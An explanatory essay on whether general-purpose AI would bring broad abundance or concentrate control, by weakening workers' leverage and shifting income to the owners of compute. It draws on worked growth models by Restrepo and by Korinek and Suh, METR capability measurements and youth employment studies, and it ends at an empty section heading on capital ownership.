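# How the same AI capabilities could bring broad abundance or concentrated control over labour

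## Two results of replacing human work: more output and less need for people

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of work, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. Several companies are trying to build versions that could do most of what people now do for pay. If they succeed, production would get cheaper, because human time is a large part of what nearly everything costs. The same change would also take away some of the leverage ordinary people have over those who employ and govern them, because anyone with a large project has so far needed many others to go along with it.

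The two effects can differ in size. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 a day and a machine could do the same job for $95. The machine would save the firm only $5 a day, but its availability would greatly weaken the worker's bargaining position, even if the firm never bought it. If the worker asked for a raise, the firm could respond by switching to the machine, and a walkout would cost the firm little. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use the term "so-so automation" for machines that displace people without adding much to productivity. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats their account as an analysis of AI that stays limited, and explores a darker scenario in which AI advances faster and further than people first expected.

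The idea goes back at least to the fourth century BC, when Aristotle imagined in *Politics* tools that do their own work. If the shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre without a hand to guide them, he wrote, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". Out of context, the line reads as a promise that machines will take over the drudgery and make slavery unnecessary.

Aristotle's sentence comes from a passage explaining why a household has slaves, and he defends slavery a few paragraphs later. He calls the slave a "living possession", a tool that ranks ahead of other tools. The sentence concerns what masters would need, and he does not ask what the slaves would live on once nobody needed them. He also remarks that owners rich enough to have a steward run the household spend their days on philosophy or politics, which suggests who would get the free time. The example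 also shows that being needed is not enough to give people power. Greek masters needed their slaves' work, but the slaves had almost no say in anything, because people get leverage from their work only if they can also refuse to do it.

### Terms

Capital here means everything productive other than human labour, such as machines, data centres and software. An AI system is therefore capital even when it does the work an employee used to do. It runs on compute, which is computing capacity together with its chips and energy, so an owner can enlarge an AI workforce by buying more compute. The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital. Spending on human labour is a cost that AI could remove, but it is also income that workers could lose. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that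 advises people on which problems to work on, puts this spending at around half of world GDP, or roughly $50 trillion a year.

Full automation means that machines can do all economically valuable work, mental and physical, even if people still do some of it. In an older survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Their date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two events sound nearly the same, and some of the 69-year gap between them may be due to wording. The earlier event matters more for bargaining power, because a threat to quit loses force as soon as a replacement is available.

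Dual use usually refers to technology with both civilian and military applications. Carvalho gives the standard example of nuclear technology, which can supply electricity or weapons. For labour, the more relevant sense is that one capability can serve opposite social outcomes. An AI system that can act as a doctor in every village may also be capable enough to let a ruler govern without a civil service.

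### The case for abundance

John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known statement of the hope for abundance at the start of the Great Depression. *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. If there were no major wars or large population growth, the struggle for subsistence would then be over or nearly over. Keynes expected "technological unemployment" along the way, as people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it, but he thought it would pass. He worried more about the leisure, because people bred to strive might have something like a collective nervous breakdown without work. He suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

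Keynes supposes that everyone will be eight times better off "on the average", which is compatible with almost any distribution, and he hardly discusses who will own the machines or who will hold power. He includes the fifteen-hour week to keep people content, but does not mention its other advantage, that it would have kept employers dependent on a very large number of workers.

A commentary in Project Syndicate (2014) judged that developed countries had become about as rich as Keynes forecast but had not gained the leisure he expected, since most people with jobs still worked around 40 hours a week. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, does not think AI will change this. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to ...*, quotes him predicting that even after superintelligence people will be busier than they expected, and secretly happy about it.

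Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest modern version of the abundance case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Progress would still be slowed because experiments take time, data can be scarce, and laws and habits change slowly. Even so, he envisages most diseases being defeated within five to ten years of such a system's arrival. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, enough to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head over the same period.

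Amodei is much less confident about politics, and sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy and peace as it should favour health. On work, he expects people to stay useful for a while, because if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to keep nearly everyone employed. In the long run, though, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that the current economic system stops making sense. He does not claim to know what would replace it, and suspects that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be only a small part of the answer.

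OpenAI's leaders make similar promises, with similar conditions. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, after which people could in theory have anything else, given "good governance". OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) uses abundance in a narrower sense, to mean more capable intelligence for more people at a lower cost. Altman was more direct about the harms in an earlier essay, *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). He predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero, which would create enormous wealth but shift power from labour to capital, and that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed.

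The company's 2026 statements are more direct about power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes a choice between a future where a handful of companies control superintelligence and one where power is decentralised among people, and promises to work for the second by putting AI in as many hands as possible. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They say it would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and they see people's long-term role as deciding what is worth doing.

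These are statements of intent by a company that sells the product. They also rely on people having access to AI, which gives them less power than being hard to replace. A supplier can raise the price of a model, withdraw it or keep the best version in-house, whereas a dockworker's ability to walk off the job doesn't depend on a supplier.

### The case that control concentrates

In contrast, 80,000 Hours argues that an AI workforce made up of these same machines could let a small group carry out large undertakings without persuading anyone. Such undertakings have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million people to run Amazon. Whoever leads such an enterprise has to persuade all those people that it is good, or at least acceptable.

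The number of people working on a project is only a rough guide to how many consent to its purpose. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so they had not agreed to that purpose. But any of them could have quit, talked about the work or deliberately worked slowly, so the project's managers had to keep them willing. A project with twelve people and a data centre has far fewer people who could do any of these things.

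The new ability to do without people would favour whoever had the best AI systems and the most compute. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models that they have not released to the public. If AI automates AI research, the first developer to reach that point might pull far ahead of the rest. Governments currently have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, who do the work and pay the taxes, but those reasons would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue.

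Some people building the technology share this worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population, and fears a drone army that a handful of people could operate without anyone else's cooperation. On a podcast that Fortune (2026) reported on, Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power already concentrating in a few AI companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

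80,000 Hours treats none of this as settled and calls several of its routes to extreme concentration speculative. Automated research might not produce a runaway lead, competition might keep strong models available to everyone, and voters might react in time. Carvalho is gloomier but calls the scenario a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad. In it, elites no longer depend on other people's work and see no reason to support schools or a basic income, and output might even shrink. The possibility of shrinking output directly challenges the abundance case, which mostly assumes extra output and focuses on how to share it.

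### Who receives the output, and whose consent production needs

In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an October 2026 Cheeky Pint interview, Altman said that when the industry describes its plans, members of the public hear that they will have no job and no control over their own future. These are separate complaints, though people often make them together. A monthly payment could make up for a lost wage, but it would not give the recipient any more control.

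Replacing human work raises two questions. The first is who receives the output, whether as wages, dividends or public benefits. The second is whose consent is needed for production, or roughly how many people could halt or slow a project by refusing to take part. The answers can combine in four ways.

| | Production needs the consent of many | Production needs the consent of few |
|---|---|---|
| **Many receive the output** | Prosperous and hard to ignore: good wages, and employers and governments that need people to keep working | Rich but powerless: generous payments, which those in control could cut |
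| **Few receive the output** | Poor but able to push back: low pay, but strikes and refusals still hurt | Poor and powerless: no wage, and no work to withhold |

Early industrial societies often resembled the "poor but able to push back" case. Carvalho describes how industrialisation destroyed older ways of life and brought upheaval and the threat of socialist revolution, and how governments responded with unemployment insurance, pensions, and public schooling and healthcare. Workers became more prosperous partly because it had become dangerous to ignore them.

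A debate about income alone will miss the possibility that people become rich but powerless. 80,000 Hours concedes that AI might make most people materially better off than today's very richest, even with power extremely concentrated, if the powerful chose to allow it. But rulers with nothing to fear could change their minds without consequences for themselves, and the people most willing to seize such a position may be the ones others would least want to hold it. It can be argued that the arrangement would still be tolerable, because rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to censor or torture, and because on some philosophical views a political voice matters only as protection against bad treatment. 80,000 Hours does not find these arguments compelling, and it seems right, since a benefit that depends on someone's continued goodwill is worth less than the same benefit with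 some means of defending it.

Automation moves a society from the left column to the right column. Taxes and transfers affect which row it is in, so a country could have an excellent system of payments and still move to the right column. The columns do not cover all of politics. People with no economic leverage may still have votes, courts and a free press, but it is unclear how well those would keep working without that leverage.

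### Why earlier machines posed the question less sharply

Machines have displaced workers before. Amodei notes that about 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and that the share is now in the low single digits. Better ploughs first made farmers more productive, then threshers and seed drills took over parts of the job, and finally combines and tractors did nearly all of it. As farms needed fewer people, workers moved to factories and later to offices, which needed their labour.

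Those machines also changed who held power. According to 80,000 Hours, the printing press helped shift power from the church to city merchants, and factory machinery shifted it from landowners to capitalists. But the merchants and capitalists still depended on other people's labour.

General-purpose AI might leave displaced workers without other jobs to move into, because it competes for those jobs too. Carvalho points out that industrial machines mostly took over manual tasks, which let people specialise in work that calls for intelligence, whereas AI competes for that work. Amodei gives the example of entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law, which draw on similar abilities. If a machine disrupted one of these fields, workers could move to the other two, but if it disrupted all three at once, they would have no similar work to move to. Older machines also left tasks for people, such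 as loading the raw material, whereas AI companies look for the gaps in each model's abilities and train the next one to close them.

The supply of AI also differs from that of spinning machines. No maker of spinning machines ever controlled a large part of the world's labour, but AI software can run anywhere, and Carvalho suggests that a few companies could end up controlling a large part of the world's cognitive labour force.

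AI may not have to do every job for people to lose their leverage. An employer or government that wants to act without consent only needs machines for the jobs whose holders might refuse. Wages depend heavily on what machines still cannot do, and 80,000 Hours allows that tasks only people can perform might become scarce and very valuable. Even if AI were better at everything, people could in principle keep earning by doing whatever they are least bad at. Amodei doubts that this protection would last, because if AI were thousands of times more productive than a person, the small cost of arranging the trade could make it not worthwhile.

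## What happens to output and wages when machines can do all work

Whether people could still earn a living once AI is better than they are at everything depends on what it would cost to have machines do their work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a whole economy around that cost. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. In his model, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their total earnings need not fall.

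The model rests on two assumptions. The first is that, for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can eventually do as much as one person does. Restrepo calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it amounts to full automation. The second is that the stock of compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts energy as part of compute and assumes that AI systems can control whatever machinery the job needs.

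Some work seems to need a human being. Restrepo thinks enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless system that knew them perfectly and matched the best therapists in the world. On this view, therapy would just take a lot of compute. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this is true of all work. Spectators pay to watch human athletes struggle, and it is hard to see how compute could supply that. But they don't think the exception matters much for growth, because output could still grow without limit if machines could do enough of the other work.

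### Bottleneck work and accessory work

Restrepo sorts work by what would happen if the amount of it stayed fixed while the economy grew. If bottleneck work stayed fixed, its price would rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding and housing people, science, decision making, delivery, policing and national security. Accessory work could stay fixed without its price rising indefinitely. His suggestions include the arts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists. (Restrepo used "accessory" in a July 2025 draft and "supplementary" in the October version.) He offers both lists as illustrations, since what counts as essential will depend on what people come to want.

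In the model, machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people repaired power lines. Compute and the rest of the economy would keep growing, but the number of repairers would not. Each additional repair would become more valuable, until using some compute for repairs produced more value than using it for anything else.

Restrepo argues that this is compatible with comparative advantage, the principle that would let people keep earning by doing whatever they are least bad at. If AI is like a very capable foreign country that people trade with, it need not leave any essential work solely to them, because the textbook result only requires one of the two countries to specialise. A small country that grows only wheat can't feed a huge neighbour, so the neighbour grows wheat too, and the small country has to sell at the neighbour's price. People, like the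 small country, can go on doing essential work, but alongside machines and at the price of machine work.

When machines can do all work, refusing to work gives people much less leverage, even in essential jobs such as policing and defence, which Restrepo lists as bottlenecks.

### Why output becomes a sum

Suppose a job has a compute price of 5. A person who does it frees 5 units of compute for use elsewhere, so for the purpose of counting resources that person is worth 5 units of compute. An efficient economy would place everyone in whichever of the jobs they can do saves the most. Add up the compute that all the workers save and call it H. If Q is the stock of actual compute, the economy has Q + H to work with. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. Once machines can do all bottleneck work and there is enough compute to put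 them to it, output is therefore proportional to the pool:

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Y is output and A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. If people reserve some accessory work for themselves, the formula gains a separate term for that work, which is always smaller than what those people would add if they were counted as compute.

In a standard growth model, more machines make each worker more productive, and nothing gets made without workers. When machines can do all work, output depends instead on the sum of labour and compute, so more compute raises output without making workers more productive.

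The formula determines wages, because in a competitive market a worker earns what the economy would lose if they left, which is the output produced by the compute their work saves. An employer would use compute rather than pay more, and one who paid less would lose the worker to a competitor. People in accessory work that is not automated earn less than this. The work stays with them because so many people are available to do it that their wages are below the cost of the compute that could replace them. Such jobs might last, and people might like them, but the pay would not grow with the economy.

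### One hundred people and a growing stock of compute

In an economy where A is 1 and 100 people each do work that one unit of compute could do, H is 100. With 100 units of compute, output is 200. If one person left, output would fall by one unit, so each person earns 1 and total wages are 100, or half of output.

If compute then grows to 9,900, output rises to 10,000. Each person still saves one unit of compute and still earns 1, so total wages stay at 100, but labour's share of output falls from 50% to 1%. The extra 9,800 goes to whoever owns the compute.

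The workers have also lost leverage. If half of them had stopped work when there were 100 units of compute, output would have fallen by a quarter, from 200 to 150. With 9,900 units, it would fall by 0.5%, from 10,000 to 9,950. Restrepo's title refers to this. He remarks that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, whereas in his model nobody would miss us.

He gives some rough figures for how far the labour share could fall. Estimates of what a human brain can compute run from about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, which puts all of humanity at around 10²⁵ to 10²⁸. One estimate of what computers might reach in the long run is 10⁵⁴, but his figure for 2023 is only 10²¹. Taken at face value, that would have to grow several thousandfold to match humanity on the lowest estimate. The comparison is loose, because a well-designed AI system might need far less compute for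 a job than a brain uses. In that case AI would match humanity sooner, and wages would be lower because each worker would save less compute. The formula describes where the economy ends up but doesn't predict when it gets there.

Output in this basic version grows as fast as compute. If AI also does the science, output grows at the growth rate of compute multiplied by (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With compute growing 20% a year and a β of 2, output would grow 30% a year. Restrepo stresses that this growth is not explosive, but he takes the growth of compute as given. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) let the economy reinvest its output in more machines. When they also automate research, output in their model becomes infinite in a finite time. This is impossible in a real economy, so the result is best read as a sign that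 growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

### When total wages would fall

Restrepo argues that total wages need not fall. Suppose 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before. Under constant returns, the zone would produce 1% of what the old economy did. The main economy would lose what those workers contributed, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. If the market already arranges production as well as possible, the move can't raise total output, so their current wages must be at least as large as the zone's output. The same reasoning applies to the other 99% of workers. The argument covers only the sum of all wages, so people in a particular trade could still lose badly.

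The argument depends on constant returns to scale, because otherwise the zone might produce less than its proportional share. It also depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. If the zone needs farmland, for example, it has to outbid the AI economy for it.

A small change to the example shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose output depends equally on land and on the pool of human and machine work. With 100 units of land, output is √(100 × (Q + H)), and landowners receive half of it. With 100 people and no compute, output is 100 and wages total 50. Adding 9,900 units of compute raises output tenfold, to 1,000. Landowners' income rises from 50 to 500, and the other 500 goes to the pool. People now make up only 1% of the pool, so their total wages fall by 90%, from 50 to 5.

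A similar process kept wages low for most of history. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a pre-industrial economy in which land was fixed but the population could grow, so extra workers pushed wages down to subsistence level. In purely economic terms, Korinek writes, the marginal human was dispensable. Machines and better technology then made labour the scarce factor, and the average return to labour in advanced countries rose about twentyfold over the industrial age. With AI, machines would add to the supply of labour as those extra workers once did.

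Restrepo accepts that his argument fails when there is a shared scarce resource, but he expects the effect to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of resources such as land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise. In the example it rises from 100 to 505, but this does not help a worker who owns no land.

Korinek and Suh get a less reassuring result when they add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of output. In a simulation where wages would otherwise rise forever, they peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers are no scarcer than machines. This happens even though a tenth is a modest share, but it depends on the resource staying fixed, which Restrepo disputes.

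Thompson and colleagues also note that Restrepo's model assumes people buy more of everything in the same proportions as they grow richer, whereas in fact they shift their spending towards healthcare, entertainment and education. This shift could help workers if people preferred human carers and performers, but hurt them if machines supplied those services better. They also question whether workers would be paid what they contribute. If the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, competition might no longer set pay, and the wage in the model would then be closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

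### Why wages could rise first and then collapse

The zone without AI represents an economy with no compute at all, but today's workers already have machines that make them more productive. Thompson and colleagues think it is unclear whether these workers would gain from moving to full automation.

The 100-person economy shows the difficulty. Suppose it needs two kinds of work, and output is 2√(X₁ × X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each. Without machines, 50 people do each kind, output is 100 and everyone earns 1. Then machines learn to do the first kind, with one unit of compute again replacing one person, and compute grows to 9,900. All 100 people move to the second kind. Output rises to about 1,990. Under this formula each kind of work earns half of output, so total wages are about 995. Each person earns almost ten times as much as before because people have become scarce relative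 to machines.

Then machines learn the second kind. About half the compute moves over, output jumps to 10,000, and total wages drop back to 100.

| What machines can do | Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| One of the two kinds of work | 9,900 | 1,990 | 995 | 50% |
| Both kinds, little compute | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Both kinds, much compute | 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

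Restrepo's result holds, since workers as a group earn no less at the end than they did before machines existed. But a worker who lived through the last step would have lost 90% of their pay while the economy grew fivefold.

How smoothly wages adjust during the transition depends on what limits automation. Restrepo compares two extremes. In a transition limited by compute, AI can already do many jobs but compute is scarce, so machines take over a task only when the wage for it has risen to the cost of the compute. Tasks that need little compute are automated first. Pay in a given trade dips while its workers move out of the task they are losing, then recovers, and total wages never jump downwards. In a transition limited by technology, compute is plentiful and firms use each new ability as soon as it works, so pay moves in jumps. People whose work has so far resisted automation can earn large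 premiums, like the 995 in the example, but these vanish when machines can do the last task those people could move to. If machines in the example had been able to do both kinds of work from the start, and only the stock of compute had grown, everyone would have earned 1 throughout.

Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, because jobs differ so much in the compute and new methods needed to automate them. They also cite a 2024 analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which estimated that human labour would remain cheaper in such work for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The estimate predates today's general-purpose models, which don't need a separate system for each task, but it illustrates that a machine able to do a job may still cost more than a person.

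Korinek and Suh find the same rise and fall in a model with a continuous range of tasks, which machines take over in order of complexity. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding people into fewer remaining tasks. The first effect is larger initially, but the second overtakes it before machines can do everything. In one of their examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and the tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time the share reaches 91%. Even a long period of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that wages won't fall later.

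That example holds the amount of capital fixed. When the economy can save and build more machines, labour stays scarce for longer, and wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it, each starting from a labour share of 66%:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows about 2% a year and wages keep pace, much as they have over the past century.
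- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before full automation arrives. Growth then settles at 18% a year.
- If that takes 5 years, the collapse comes after about 3.
- If there is a burst of automation but a long tail of hard tasks remains, wages collapse and then start to recover around year 9, once there is enough capital to make people scarce again.

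These numbers come from chosen parameters and aren't forecasts. In the fourth case wages collapse only temporarily, but someone looking at the data in year 5 couldn't distinguish this from a permanent collapse. Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different skills, and find that an ever smaller group of stars could earn ever more while most of the labour force lost out, a split that an average wage would hide.

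### How far machines have replaced people so far

The evaluation nonprofit METR publishes the best-known measure of what AI can do unaided, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

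METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. A model that fails half the time also can't simply take over from an employee, because someone has to check which of its attempts failed.

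Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. One explanation is that developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics and less well for choosing a research direction.

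OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to give the agents, so the rates cover only tasks that someone thought worth trying.

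The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users' bills at $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, more than most skilled people earn. OpenAI presumably pays less than list prices, but compute is still a significant cost at this level of use. Both limits in Restrepo's model appear here, since agents still fail at some tasks and others may be too expensive to hand over outside a leading laboratory.

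Software also gives a clear example of a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If coding were one of the two equally important kinds of work in the example above, a 180% increase in it would raise output by 67%. The smaller actual increase suggests that coding is less than half of the job. Deciding what to build, reviewing it and getting people to use it still take time, and more code does little to speed them up.

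The evidence on jobs is mixed and mostly concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), at Stanford, compared young workers across occupations in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young ...* and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The two findings are consistent, because a firm that needs fewer people can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone, which affects newcomers first.

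Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). This is a good reason not to attribute all of any fall in youth hiring to AI. It doesn't explain the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs in the Stanford and French data, though exposed jobs such as programming may also have suffered for other reasons, such as the rise in interest rates that began in 2022.

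None of the three studies describes anything like the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios. One would expect this if machines could do only some kinds of work, but also if a collapse were still a few years away.

### How soon the rest might follow

Forecasts differ by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) said 2047. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate Patel published in November.

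The forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. Outperforming most professionals is easier than doing all work, and physical work may take longer to automate. They were also made at different times. The Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, while Patel changed his mind in November, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also shortened his timelines that month, after METR reported that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back research, but he still finds it plausible that compute will become the limit later.

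In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that asking when AI will reach some level of ability is the wrong focus. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that people and organisations, which change more slowly than the technology, will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's results and the gap between code and releases both support their view, at least for now.

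Their argument is more about how fast the change happens than where it ends. Slow organisations would be another limit alongside compute and technology, and would spread out the jumps in pay that Restrepo expects when technology alone sets the pace. Workers would also keep some leverage in the meantime, since a firm that needs three years to reorganise around AI can't use it to replace people who walk out next week. How long they keep it depends partly on how hard firms try to reorganise faster, and repeated walkouts would give firms a reason to do so.

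## Why ownership of capital would decide who becomes rich

In its last version, the 100-person economy has 9,900 units of compute and an output of 10,000. Wages come to 100, and the other 9,900 goes to whoever owns the compute. If all 100 people own equal amounts, each gets 99 from their compute and 1 from their job, for an income of 100. If one person owns all the compute, that person gets 9,901 and everyone else gets 1. The machines, the jobs and the output are the same in both cases. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all the income), is 0 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

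Equal ownership could also restore some of the leverage that people lose when machines can do their jobs. If half of the 100 people stopped working, output would fall by 0.5%. If they could also switch off their own compute, output would fall by half, from 10,000 to 5,000. But people have this leverage only if they control what their machines do. Someone with 1% of the shares in a company that runs all the compute gets the same income but can't switch any of it off.

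### When more capital means a larger capital share

Today no owner could take 99% of output, because production still requires workers as well as capital. As capital accumulates, its share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace labour with capital. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of equipment, the elasticity is 2 if firms respond by using 2% more equipment per worker, and 0.5 if they use only 0.5% more.

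The elasticity also determines how fast the return on capital falls as capital becomes plentiful. At an elasticity of 2, doubling the capital per worker lowers its return relative to wages by about 30%. Owners have twice as much capital, which more than makes up for the lower return, so their share of income rises. At an elasticity of 0.5, the relative return falls by 75% and their share shrinks. At an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel out and their share stays the same.

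Economists often assume that the elasticity stays constant however much capital there is. In that case:

capital share = a × kᵉ / (a × kᵉ + 1 − a), where e = 1 − 1/σ

Here a is the starting capital share, k is the factor by which capital per worker has grown, and σ is the elasticity. Suppose the starting share is 40% and capital per worker grows a hundredfold. If σ is 0.5, then e is −1, a × kᵉ is 0.004, and the capital share falls to 0.004/0.604, or about 0.7%. If σ is 2, then e is ½, a × kᵉ is 4, and the share rises to 4/4.6, or about 87%.

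The table applies this to an economy that starts with an output of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners.

| Elasticity | Output | Total wages | Owners' income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 165.6 | 164.5 | 1.1 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 631 | 379 | 252 | 40% |
| 2 | 2,116 | 276 | 1,840 | 87% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4,060 | 60 | 4,000 | 98.5% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, owners end up with 100 times as much capital but earn 97% less from it in total. At an elasticity of 2, they earn 46 times as much, and wages rise from 60 to 276 even though labour's share falls from 60% to 13%. Wages stay the same only in the last row, which corresponds to Restrepo's model, where output is the sum of human and machine work. At any elasticity above 1, people who live on wages keep falling further behind people who own capital.

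### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that AI would move the economy from the top row of such a table towards the bottom. Philip Trammell is an economist at the research group Epoch, and Dwarkesh Patel is the podcaster whose forecasts appear above. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until something like a major war interrupts it. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on what they save. Piketty found, for example, that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

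This can only drive income inequality ever higher if capital's share of income holds steady or rises as capital accumulates, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of at least 1. Piketty thought it had been above 1 for centuries. Like most economists, Trammell and Patel think capital and labour have mostly complemented each other. For example, a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. When the rich accumulated more hammers, they bid down the return on hammers and bid up the wages of people who could use them, which kept inequality in check.

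A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Other evidence supports this. Among countries with the latest technology, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. If capital could easily replace labour, they would have had more reason to improve capital. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that do the same job, for example, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. And if capital had been able to multiply without extra workers, better technology should have kept raising the growth rate, but growth in the richest economies has been roughly steady.

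Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the mid-20th century than before or since. Their capital share dipped in that period, when it should have risen. Trammell and Patel point out that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who found that the dip disappeared once he left out housing and adjusted for depreciation and the prices of capital goods.

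All of this evidence concerns machines that needed people somewhere in the process. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated. When everyone who works along the supply chain is counted, about half of the income from making computers and electronics in the US goes to capital, and that share has been very stable. If capital's share approached 100% for some product, that would be a better sign of a break with the past than factory closures.

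The overall capital share is a less clear signal. Trammell and Patel say it has historically ranged from 20% to 40% in developed countries and recently reached 44% in American business outside farming. Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind and joined the interview with Patel, disputed that labour's share has fallen at all. He attributed the apparent decline to changes in accounting methods over the past few decades. Either way, most income still goes to labour.

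### Who owns the capital now

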